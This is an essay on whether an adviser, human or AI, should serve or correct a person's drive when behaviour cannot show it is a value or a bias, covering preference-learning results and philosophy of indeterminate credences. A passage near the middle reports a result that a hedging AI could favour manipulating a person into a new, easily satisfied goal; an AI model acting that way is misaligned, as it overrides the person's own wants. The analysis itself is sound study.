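# Hedging between value and bias readings of a drive when no fact decides

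## The two readings of a drive and the policy of hedging

Trustees, carers, financial advisers and, increasingly, AI systems make choices on behalf of other people. To choose well, they need some idea of what the person cares about, and much of their evidence is the person's own behaviour. But people act on habits, temptations and the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists call cognitive biases, as well as on what they value. Here, a *drive* means any standing pull on a person's choices. Whoever acts for that person has to decide, for each drive, whether to serve it or correct for it.

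Mara, for example, has inherited her mother's house. She lives in another city, the roof needs work, and a buyer has made a fair offer, but she keeps putting off the sale. An adviser acting for her, human or artificial, can interpret her reluctance in two ways. On the *value reading*, it shows that she cares about the house and what happened in it. On the *bias reading*, it is an error to correct for. People tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect, and Mara's reluctance may be an instance of it. Asking her has not helped, because she doesn't know which reading is right either.

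The adviser has three options. Each number measures how well an option serves Mara if the reading at the head of that column is correct.

| Option | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 0 |
| Sell | 0 | 10 |
| Let it out | 6 | 6 |

Renting out the house keeps it in the family and brings in some money. It is a *middle option*, meaning that it is second best on both readings.

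A common way to decide is the *hedging policy*. The adviser gives each reading a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the highest expected value. If p is the credence in the value reading, the credence in the bias reading is 1 − p. Keeping has an expected value of 10p, selling 10(1 − p), and letting 6 regardless of p. The adviser therefore picks keeping when p is above 0.6, selling when p is below 0.4, and letting when p is in between. At even odds, keeping and selling are each worth 5 and letting is worth 6, so the adviser finds Mara a tenant.

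How often the middle option wins depends on how good it is. If letting were worth 9 on both readings, it would win for any p between 0.1 and 0.9, and if it were worth 4, it would never win. The calculation also makes a large assumption, without defending it, that both columns use the same scale, so that a 10 on the left counts for as much as a 10 on the right. If we double the value column, because Mara might have twice as much at stake if she really loves the place, letting wins only when p is between 0.25 and about 0.43. At even odds, the adviser would then keep the house.

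Choices like this are called Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also credit Regan (1980) and Parfit (2011). In one well-known version, floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and if the rescuer does nothing, ten die. At even odds, blocking either shaft saves 50 miners in expectation, while doing nothing saves 90. Doing nothing seems clearly right, even though the rescuer knows that blocking one of the shafts would turn out better. So it is not always a mistake to choose an option one knows to be second best, though in this case there is a fact about which shaft the miners are in.

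### Why behaviour fits both readings

*Three anchorings*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares three situations in which people price chocolates. In the first, subjects look at the last two digits of their social security number, consider whether they would pay that sum, and then name the price they would really pay. Higher digits lead to higher prices. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and Armstrong knows of nobody who defends it by saying that people value paying prices close to a number they have just seen. In the second, one vendor is polite and another is very rude. Armstrong expects people to offer the rude vendor less and to disagree about whether that is a bias. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting, and the difference in price is a preference.

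In each case, one detail changes and the price changes with it. The pattern of prices doesn't show which change is an error and which is a preference. People who judge the three cases rely on a view they already hold about which details should matter. Mara's reluctance to sell her house seems closest to the case of the rude vendor. If she had bought an identical house as an investment, she would sell it next week. Some people will think that where a house came from is as irrelevant as the digits, and others that it is as good a reason as taste.

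Still, an adviser might hope to estimate the credence p from a longer record of what Mara has done. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how this inference could work. They simulated people who walk through a small grid of streets to find a meal, and who may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open or may give in to temptation. They modeled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the effect. Someone who discounts this way can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Each hypothesis about a walker specifies what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how random their choices are. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability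 for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how likely the observed walk would be if that hypothesis were true.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a walker goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. Counting visits suggests that the walker prefers donuts, but their model gives a probability of 0.59 (95 per cent interval ±0.05) that the walker prefers the cafe. When they showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 per cent, give or take 7 points, inferred a preference for the cafe. The result is in the direction they hoped for, but the margin does not exclude an even split.

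If the adviser uses that 0.59 as the credence in the bias reading in Mara's table, selling is worth 5.9 and letting is worth 6, so the adviser lets the house. At 0.64, the upper end of the interval, the adviser sells. Evans and colleagues also report that the probability rises above 0.59 when they assume that very noisy choices are less likely to begin with. That assumption could therefore change the adviser's decision, even though it doesn't seem to be about what Mara values.

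The inference can make progress only because Evans and colleagues supplied a short list of ways in which a person can go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such a list. They describe a person using a *reward function* R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a *planner* p (not the adviser's credence), which takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, a full specification of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair of a reward function and a planner is compatible with an observed policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy.

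Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy regardless. Applied to Mara, who turns down every offer, the compatible pairs include these:

- a sound planner with a reward for having the house;
- a planner that overrates whatever she already owns, with a reward for money and freedom;
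- a planner that refuses offers come what may, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with a reward for getting rid of the house.

Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never come up.

The last two pairs are absurd, but the paper's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual remedy when absurd ones fit the data, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and three degenerate pairs need hardly any code beyond that, so all three are close to the minimum length. The first has the planner that ignores its input. The second has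 a planner that selects the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third flips the sign of both parts of the second. Flipping both signs also works on a sensible pair, because a person who competently pursues R behaves the same as one who competently thwarts the opposite of R, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

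An adviser who relied on simplicity would therefore have one very short account in which Mara wants to do everything she does, including anchoring on random digits, and another, equally short, in which she wants nothing. Neither account helps the adviser choose between the readings in the table.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is shortest, so the proofs assume a "reasonable" language in which the few operations involved take little code. That assumption seems fair. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch why simplicity still doesn't pick out the sensible pair when running time is counted as well as length. They only conjecture that a sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it must contain so much detail, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

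Armstrong and Mindermann argue that breaking the tie takes a *normative assumption*, a prior belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. In probabilistic terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined until someone specifies how likely each planner is. The menu that Evans and colleagues used is such an assumption, and so is Mara's table, which cuts the endless list of possible rewards to two. These assumptions affect how well hedging works. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that if no reward function is ruled out, every course of action risks at least half of the largest possible loss. Renting out Mara's house risks a loss of only 4 out of 10, which is below half only because someone ruled out all the other rewards beforehand.

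In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann run the hedging calculation and find that it can favor manipulation. They imagine an AI system that can either leave a person alone or manipulate them into pursuing a new goal. The system is nearly sure that the person's original reward is the true one, but it gives a small credence to a "twisted" reward on which the new goal would count as what the person wanted. Suppose that leaving Mara alone is worth 10, and that talking her into a passion for something cheap and plentiful is worth 8 by her original wants and 100 if the new passion counts. A credence of 0.05 in the twisted reward makes the manipulation worth 12.6. The system can also choose which passion to induce, and will look for one that is easy to satisfy. Hedging is cautious in Mara's table because letting is the only compromise there, not because the policy has a built-in preference for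 caution.

### Work since 2018

Later research has mostly looked for plausible assumptions that are still strong enough to help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes two obvious approaches. A list of known biases is only as good as present psychology, and an algorithm that learns biases along with preferences runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's result unless something limits the errors it can infer. The paper suggests assuming resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and computing power. Building this idea into the prior rules out planners that are perverse for no reason, and the paper says it "may" avoid the problem. It would certainly rule out the reading that Mara is trying to lose her house. It is less clear whether it would decide between love of a house and the endowment effect, because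 a mental shortcut and a value can each explain the same refusal.

A wrong assumption causes its own problems. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that any simple model of how behaviour relates to preferences will be false of real people, and derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. Other work tries to improve the models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the work of Evans and colleagues by including what a person pays attention to. In the training of language models on human ratings, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that earlier methods adjust for bias by the type of situation, and so discount every answer given in a situation that invites bias,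 including answers from people who were not biased.

People who are still finding out what they like raise a related difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can recover under different assumptions about the learner. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, copying the learner's latest action is enough to keep track of the best option. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values each option, because for any method there is a learner on whom its errors keep accumulating. If the learner instead chooses better options with exponentially higher probability, and its estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover these values too. The hedging policy needs them, because an adviser who knows only which option is best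 on each reading can't tell whether letting is worth 6 or 4, and at 4 the policy rules it out.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from experience. A user with a fixed bias registers some successes as failures, or some failures as successes, at constant rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different success rates. An observer who sees only actions can therefore learn nothing about which type they are watching, so they keep their initial credence. In simulations, three classification methods, including the theoretically best one, stayed at 50 per cent accuracy. An adviser in that position who began at even odds about Mara would go on letting the house for ever, with only the starting assumption to support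 the decision.

Intervention works better against confirmation bias, which leads a user to discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force one option to fail repeatedly, and a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one has given up. About 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely, as did 27 rounds of a gentler procedure that never forces the user's choice. The same method can fail entirely against the fixed distortion, and it is not known whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias. These results all come from simulated users, and Biechy and colleagues consider 16 engineered failures far too disruptive for a real person.

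### Unknown, underdetermined, indeterminate

There are three different situations in which the adviser can't tell whether the drive is a value or a bias, and hedging looks much better in some than in others.

The answer is *unknown* when a fact settles the question but the adviser does not have it. For example, Mara may have told her sister in confidence that she would be relieved to see the house go, and that relief would settle the question. The adviser could find out with one phone call. An adviser who considers the two readings equally likely and then learns which is correct gets 10 for certain instead of 6, so the information is worth up to 4 units.

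Behaviour *underdetermines* whether a drive is a value or a bias when everything Mara does, or would do, fits both readings equally well. Other kinds of evidence may still settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns this kind of underdetermination.

Whether Mara's reluctance is a value or a bias is *indeterminate* when no fact, known or unknown, settles it. In that case, the sister's testimony, complete accounts of Mara's brain and history, and everything Mara would say after long reflection would together still not answer the question, so a phone call could not reveal which reading is correct.

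Underdetermination does not entail indeterminacy, because a question that behaviour leaves open may be settled by some other fact. The converse does hold, since if no fact settles the question, no fact about behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the behaviour is the same. Looking at the procedure Alice follows could settle the question. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are *below* one half, she wants him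 to win. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if one knows what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is hard enough in a program and much harder in a brain, but there is still a fact to find. Similarly, the user in Biechy and colleagues' work is biased or unbiased by construction, however little the actions reveal.

So the results on preference learning do not show that any drive is indeterminate, though some of the evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann collect may make one suspect that some are. People and cultures differ in what they judge rational, and people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. If such judgements are all we have to go on, there may be no answer to whether some drives are values or biases. But we would also expect people to disagree and waver if there were an answer and they were bad at finding it. Suppose, for the sake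 of argument, that Mara's drive is indeterminate.

Philosophers already have a vocabulary for questions without answers, which they developed to discuss vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. In a row of painted tiles that runs from clear red to clear orange in steps too small to see, a tile in the middle is a borderline case of "red". Better light, a closer look or a spectrometer would not settle whether it is red, because one can know its exact shade and still have no answer.

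A *sharpening* is one admissible way of settling every such question by drawing a line somewhere along the row and counting every tile on one side as red. To be admissible, it must leave the clear cases unchanged, and if it counts a tile as red, it must count every redder tile as red too. Many sharpenings meet these conditions, and none is the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when people draw a line for a practical purpose, others judge it by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of ordinary usage it preserves, because no one can check whether it is true.

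A claim is *determinately true* if it is true on every sharpening, and *determinately false* if it is false on every sharpening. "This patch is red" is neither, because some sharpenings count the patch as red and others don't. "This patch is either red or not red" is determinately true, because every sharpening counts the patch as one or the other. *Supervaluation* is the method of asserting a claim only if it is true on every sharpening.

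Two sharpenings are enough for Mara's drive, one on which it is a value and one on which it is a bias. Each has its own column in the table. It is determinately true that her reluctance is either a value or a bias, but it is not determinately true that it is a value or determinately true that it is a bias. "Keeping is the best option" and "Selling is the best option" each hold on one sharpening and fail on the other. "Letting is the best option" fails on both, so it is determinately false, but the hedging policy recommends letting at even odds.

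The rescuer at the mine also picks an act that is certainly not the best, and is right to. But the rescuer's 0.5 is confidence that the miners are in shaft A, which someone will eventually go down and check. Every fact about Mara is already known, so it is much harder to say what the adviser's 0.5 could be confidence in. Critics of the policy argue that the number therefore has no content, and some of them would instead choose by using sets of credences or the sharpenings themselves.

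## The argument that the credences mean nothing

Under the hedging policy, an adviser with a credence of 0.5 in the value reading should rent out Mara's house. The argument against that credence has four steps.

1. A credence in a claim is a state that responds to evidence about the claim, guides bets on it and aims to be accurate.
2. If someone knows that no fact settles the claim, no state of theirs can do these jobs.
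3. So the adviser's 0.5 is not a degree of belief in the value reading.
4. An expected value computed from the 0.5 therefore lacks the justification that expected values usually have.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which conflates several claims. A state might guide bets even if it doesn't respond to evidence, and people could then reasonably disagree about whether it is still a credence. So each role a credence plays needs its own test.

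### Evidence

In ordinary uncertainty, a credence helps determine how much information is worth. Learning which reading is correct is worth up to 4 units to Mara's adviser at even odds, but only 1 at a credence of 0.9, when keeping already gives 9. The calculation uses only the credence and the table, so it gives the same values when the adviser knows that there is no answer. At even odds, such an adviser who followed the policy strictly would give up anything short of 4 units of Mara's welfare to consult an oracle that infallibly reports which reading is correct.

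No such source could exist. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, imagines an honest and cooperative speaker who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full. Someone who can't see it asks whether the glass is "pretty full". The speaker can foresee that either a yes or a no would make the questioner less confident that the glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full. An oracle that knew everything about Mara would face the same problem. It could describe her memories and habits, but the adviser already knows about those, and a bare "yes, it's a value" would wrongly suggest that she is a clear case.

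A defender of the policy can point out that some ordinary credences are also about questions that evidence can't settle. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died, and a credence of 0.5 seems fine. But an oracle could report the answer about Caesar, because there was a number and it was odd or even. We can't imagine an oracle reporting on Mara without changing her, perhaps by giving her the secret relief that she might have confessed to her sister, and then the report is about a different woman. Step 2 seems right about evidence, and the price of 4 units doesn't measure the worth of anything.

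### Bets

Two people who bet on whether Mara's reluctance is a value or a bias will never learn who won. They could appoint a judge and pay out on the verdict, but then their odds would depend on how they expected the judge to rule. A bettor who knew the judge was sentimental would bet on "value" without being any more confident that the reluctance is one.

The decision about the house is a sort of bet, though, with Mara's welfare as the stake, and the adviser has to place that bet whether or not anything settles it. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies a choice of this kind using the Cabinet, a machine he takes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter the machine, and a person we call Omega will come out. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a last party.

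In one version, the Cabinet has a 50 per cent chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and a 50 per cent chance of destroying him and building someone else. Investing is worth 100 to him if he survives and −100 if he doesn't, while refusing is worth 10 or −90. Investing therefore has an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he invests. In the other version, the Cabinet alters him in a way that makes it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Williams uses the same four payoffs, but finds that Alpha now has no rule for combining them, because the 0.5 weights in the first version were known chances and this version has none.

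Alpha could know that there is no fact and still act as if he had a credence. Williams describes a *threshold* pattern, in which Alpha invests when the prize for Omega exceeds some fixed level and refuses when it falls short, as someone who maximised expected value would. It is much less clear what could make one threshold the right one.

People in this position may also not act like bettors at all. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, reports an argument by Ruth Chang about a donor torn between an arts charity and a charity for the homeless. If the donor were just uncertain which gift was better, with the expected values exactly tied, an extra penny for one side would break the tie. But the donor stays torn. The same seems true of Mara's adviser. Suppose letting is impossible, so keeping and selling are worth 5 each at even odds, and the buyer then adds $50 to the offer. The policy now favours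 selling, but an adviser who couldn't decide before is unlikely to find that $50 settles it. Chang herself denies that such comparisons of value are indeterminate, so the argument shows only that being torn can differ from having a credence of 0.5, not that every indeterminate question leaves people torn in this way.

### Accuracy

The third job is accuracy, which requires an account of what beliefs aim at. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, starts from the ordinary rule that one should believe a claim if it is true and not believe it if it is false, and he keeps this rule for indeterminate claims. The adviser ought then to be certain of the value reading on the sharpening where Mara's drive is a value, and to reject that reading completely on the sharpening where it is a bias. It is therefore indeterminate whether the accurate credence is 1 or 0, but a credence of 0.5 is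 not accurate on either sharpening.

A credence of 0.5 in heads is also a half away from the truth however the coin lands, so that distance can't be the whole objection. Williams adds a second rule, that a rational credence in a claim is its expected truth value over the situations one cannot rule out. For a coin there are two situations, with truth values of 1 and 0, and the expected value is 0.5. Mara's adviser knows every fact, so there is only one situation. The claim's truth value there is 1 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, so neither sharpening gives the adviser two values to average.

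Williams shows the difference with a coloured patch in a bag. You give credence 0.5 to the patch being clearly red and 0.5 to its being a particular borderline shade. Your credence that the patch is red should be 1 if "red" is sharpened to include the borderline shade, and 0.5 if it is sharpened to exclude it. Someone who treated whether the borderline shade is red as a further coin toss would arrive at 0.75, which Williams calls "definitely wrong", since no sharpening gives that credence.

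Measuring inaccuracy does not show that the middle figure reflects anything about Mara. Under the usual squared error, a credence of 0.5 in the value reading scores 0.25 on both sharpenings, while a credence of 1 scores 0 on one and 1 on the other. An error of 0.25 is smaller than the average of 0 and 1, but taking that average already gives each sharpening a weight of one half, which is what the measurement was supposed to justify. A person who wanted only to minimize the worst error would choose 0.5 without any weights, but they would do so for every claim they knew to be indeterminate, so the number would reflect only their caution.

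Williams's argument damages the hedging policy, but it does not support step 3, because a 0.5 that is the wrong credence on every sharpening is still a credence. The argument also depends on keeping the ordinary rule about truth. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams notes that a philosopher who thinks indeterminate claims are untrue will recommend no confidence in them, and one who thinks truth comes in degrees will recommend a credence equal to a claim's degree of truth.

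### Wondering and hoping

Credences usually keep company with other attitudes. Williams gives the example of someone who may have promised a candidate his vote at a party. If he has forgotten what he said, he can wonder whether he promised, ask the other guests, and hope that he didn't. If he remembers every word and knows that it was a borderline case of promising, these attitudes seem out of place, because he knows that there is nothing to find out. An adviser who knew every fact about Mara, and knew that they settled nothing, would be just as odd if they lay awake hoping that her reluctance was a value. (They might lie awake over what to do about the house, but that is a different question.)

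Williams offers this as a first impression that a good theory might overturn. For instance, wondering makes sense if a hidden fact settles every borderline case. There is also evidence that people keep giving opinions where step 2 might lead one to expect them to stop. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, observes that as people judge a series of cases, their opinion gets weaker and then the contrary opinion gets stronger, with no stretch in between where they agree that there is no fact of the matter. He grants that this simplifies how people judge, but thinks the basic pattern holds.

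So most people seem to have graded attitudes to borderline cases. But step 2 concerns someone who has already concluded that there is no fact, and most of these people haven't. Their graded attitudes may also be real but not be credences.

### Schiffer's second kind of partial belief

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer took this last possibility seriously. He distinguished *standard partial belief*, which is ordinary credence and ought to obey the laws of probability, from *vagueness-related partial belief*, which people have about borderline cases and which follows different rules. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explains the difference with two coins. If you are about to toss both, you should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Suppose instead that the first coin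 is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and that you half-believe each claim. You are not guessing here, so multiplying the two halves to get 0.25 seems wrong, and it does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old.

Schiffer used this attitude to explain what indeterminacy is. On his account, a claim is indeterminate if someone in ideal conditions could rationally have a vagueness-related partial belief in it. He therefore couldn't distinguish the two kinds of belief in the simplest way, by saying that we have the second kind when we think there is no fact, because that would make the explanation circular. He had to distinguish them by their rules instead, and MacFarlane's main complaint is that the rules don't work.

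Schiffer borrowed rules from a logic with degrees of truth and applied them to claims that a person is sure are indeterminate. The degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and the degree of "A and B" is the lower of the two. Suppose Tek and Tim are both borderline tall, but you know that Tek is taller. You believe "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4, so "Tek is not tall" also gets 0.5. By these rules, you should believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, the same degree as "Tim and Tek are both tall". But since Tek is taller, it should be out of the question that Tim is tall and Tek is not.

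Mara's case has the same problem. If the adviser believes to degree 0.5 that her reluctance is a value and to degree 0.5 that it is not, the rules require the adviser to believe to degree 0.5 that it both is and is not a value. Schiffer accepted results of this kind. On the method of sharpenings, the contradiction is determinately false, since no sharpening makes it true.

MacFarlane also tried the rules on cases that mix ordinary uncertainty with vagueness. Schiffer's basic law is that a person's two kinds of partial belief in a claim and in its negation, four numbers in all, add up to 1. MacFarlane describes a man who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and applies the rules suggested by Schiffer's worked examples to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall". The four numbers add up to 0.97. Even this small discrepancy matters because Schiffer defines the second kind of belief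 by its rules, so a mistake in the rules leaves it unclear which attitude he has defined.

MacFarlane still finds the basic idea compelling and hopes that someone works it out. According to Field (2016), in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, one of Schiffer's two new theses is that it is indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters. This raises a further difficulty, because it would put in doubt even the claim that Mara's drive is either a value or not.

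Even a finished version of Schiffer's theory would not be enough to justify the hedging policy. The rules MacFarlane examines govern how partial beliefs combine with one another. The policy multiplies a degree of belief by a payoff, and the usual reasons for doing so apply to states that obey the laws of probability. If the adviser's 0.5 is a vagueness-related partial belief, step 3 is literally false, because the 0.5 is a degree of belief of some sort, but step 4 still stands.

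### Credence as a pattern of choice

A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can reject step 1 instead. Perhaps the only job of a credence that matters is guiding choice. The adviser's credence could then come from a series of hypothetical offers, with no need to consult evidence or settle a bet. Suppose letting the house is worth 1 on both readings, then 2, then 3, and so on until the adviser is indifferent between letting it and keeping it. If that happens at 5, the adviser's credence in the value reading is 0.5 by definition, because the expected value of keeping the house is 10 times that credence.

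Williams's *Vagueness as Indecision* explores a related idea from MacFarlane and Daniel Elstein, that uncertainty about a borderline case is uncertainty about how to treat it. We can treat something as red to a greater or lesser degree. Someone who would pay a pound for a red apple and 95p for one of a doubtful shade treats the second apple as very nearly red. Similarly, an adviser who gives half weight to Mara's attachment treats it as a value to some extent, whatever the facts are.

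This gives the number a meaning, but the number can then justify less. If Mara's sister asks why there are tenants in the house, the adviser can't usefully answer that the credence was 0.5, because the 0.5 only summarizes the adviser's readiness to choose tenants in cases like this one. The functionalist can rightly say that the summary imposes some discipline, since a single number has to fit all the adviser's choices. But an adviser who always acted on 0.9 would be just as consistent.

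The functionalist needs a standard for good treatment to prefer one number to another, and Williams's cases show when there is one. A recipe for meringues tells the cook to add sugar when the egg whites are just stiff. It would be perverse to worry about whether they are *really* just stiff, because the cook can ask whether adding sugar now will make good meringues. In a paint shop, though, the staff may put a reddish-orange tin on either shelf. Mara's adviser can't settle the matter as the cook does, because whether treating her reluctance as a value will serve her well depends, according to the table, on whether it is a value. The paint shop's freedom doesn't seem appropriate either, with someone's family home at stake.

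### Normative silence

All the replies so far assume there is a right attitude to a claim one knows to be indeterminate. Williams questioned this in a 2012 paper, arguing that indeterminacy is *normatively silent*. According to Bowen's summary in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences* (2023), Williams held that no norm, logical or otherwise, restricts the attitude a person may take to such a claim. If he is right, step 2 is too strong. The adviser may have a credence of 0.5, though nothing recommends it over 0.2 or over having no credence at all.

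The silence has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker claim is that indeterminacy covers several phenomena, which call for different attitudes. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, Williams mentions having argued for examples of this. When a person's identity fades slowly over a very long life, he argued, one should believe to a matching degree that the same person is still there. But when one person splits into two, one should fully accept both that the original is identical to a given successor and that the original is not. On the weaker claim, the adviser still has to find out which kind of indeterminacy Mara's is. The stronger claim is that even within a single kind, no attitude is the right one, and examples of different kinds do not support that.

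Bowen takes a position in between, called *modest pluralism*, which lets a person choose among several attitudes as long as each is a set of probability functions or a set of such sets. Since a set can have one member, this view may well permit the adviser's 0.5. It would exclude the attitude that Schiffer described.

### A proof that the credence should be zero

Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, prove something that puts pressure on the 0.5 from another side. Write Cr(A) for a person's credence in A, and Cr(B | A) for the credence they would have in B after learning A with certainty and nothing else. Santorio and Williams make four assumptions about any rational person:

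- *Certainty*: if Cr(A) = 1, then Cr(A is determinate) = 1.
- *Identity*: Cr(A | A) = 1.
- *Bound*: if Cr(B | A) = 1, then Cr(B) is at least as high as Cr(A).
- *Closure*: if a rational person gives A some credence above 0 and then learns it, their new state of belief is also rational.

The last three are standard in the Bayesian theory of belief. Certainty is new, and Santorio and Williams motivate it with bets. Someone who is certain that Frida is tall should stake almost anything on it, but it would be strange to do that while suspecting there is no determinate fact about whether she is tall.

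Let V be the claim that Mara's drive is a value, and suppose the adviser's credence in V is 0.5. By Closure, the adviser could learn V and still be rational. By Identity, they would then be certain of V, and by Certainty they would also be certain that V is determinate. So Cr(V is determinate | V) = 1, and Bound requires the adviser's *present* credence in "V is determinate" to be at least 0.5. But the adviser knows that V is indeterminate, so this credence is 0. To avoid the contradiction, the credence in V must also be 0. By the same reasoning, so must the credence in the bias reading.

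The proof rules out combining all four assumptions with a middling credence in something one knows to be indeterminate. It does not depend on exact numbers and works with only three grades of belief, so it also counts against an adviser who suspends judgement and ranks that above outright disbelief. But it does not support step 3, because its conclusion is that the adviser should have a credence in the value reading, and that this credence should be 0.

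Santorio and Williams themselves find that conclusion implausible in general. Some philosophers think it is now indeterminate whether you will catch this afternoon's train, but they don't conclude that you should be sure you will miss it. So we probably have to give up one of the assumptions, at least for some claims, and which one we give up matters for Mara's adviser.

The obvious assumption to give up is Closure. If there is no fact about V, nobody can learn V, and the update in the proof can never happen. Michael Caie has shown that, given standard Bayesian assumptions, Certainty is equivalent to the claim that people can learn only perfectly determinate things. That claim is controversial, and Andrew Bacon argues that what we learn from perception and testimony is often vague. A defender of the hedging policy who gives up Closure can keep the adviser's 0.5, but must admit that nobody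 could ever learn V and so no oracle could ever change that credence. This concedes the point about evidence in step 2.

Bound has a similar weakness. It follows from the usual formula for conditional credence, Cr(A and B) = Cr(B | A) × Cr(A), but one could restrict the formula to cases in which the person learns something determinate. Caie's result shows that this restriction is consistent, though Santorio and Williams say it still needs a philosophical justification.

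Escaping the argument by weakening Certainty is harder than it looks. Perhaps you can be certain that a rose is red while slightly doubting that it is *determinately* red. Santorio and Williams rerun the proof with "nearly certain" in the right places, and find that the credence in a claim known to be indeterminate must then be near 0, which still excludes 0.5. They also replace "determinate" with "true on at least three quarters of the sharpenings". In Mara's case the value reading is true on only one of two sharpenings, so that version applies to her too. Denying Certainty outright does work, and Williams's own account of accuracy seems to require it. A person can then fully believe that a borderline patch is red while knowing that this is indeterminate. But that person's credence is 1, and the hedging policy requires 0.5.

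The paper's comparison with "must" makes the proof look less decisive. If you are certain that it is raining, you should be certain that it must be raining, in the sense that your evidence leaves no alternative. If "it must be raining" replaces "A is determinate", the same steps show that your credence that it must be raining is at least as high as your credence that it is raining. That is absurd for anyone who is unsure whether it is raining. For "must", Santorio and Williams suspect that Closure or the formula behind Bound is at fault, because whenever you learn about the rain you also learn about your own state of mind. They doubt that this explanation carries over to determinacy, which on most views has nothing to do with anyone's state of mind.

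### Meaningless or arbitrary

Step 3 charges that the adviser's 0.5 is *meaningless*, meaning that it represents no state of belief. Much of this material supports the milder charge that the 0.5 is *arbitrary*, meaning that it represents a state of belief but nothing favours it over 0.3 or 0.7. Normative silence and the functionalist reply both answer the charge of meaninglessness but not the charge of arbitrariness.

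The charge that the credences are arbitrary has different consequences for Mara than the charge that they are meaningless. Arbitrariness may be harmless. Every credence between 0.4 and 0.6 leads the adviser to let the house, so the adviser could say that the exact figure doesn't matter. But if letting is worth only 5.1, the adviser's groundless choice between 0.45 and 0.55 decides whether Mara keeps her mother's house. One response is to use a range of credences instead of a single number. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise credences, concedes that the edges of such a range are also arbitrary, but argues that a range is less arbitrary than a single number. If the 0.5 is meaningless, it doesn't help to use a range or to check that nearby numbers give the same result.

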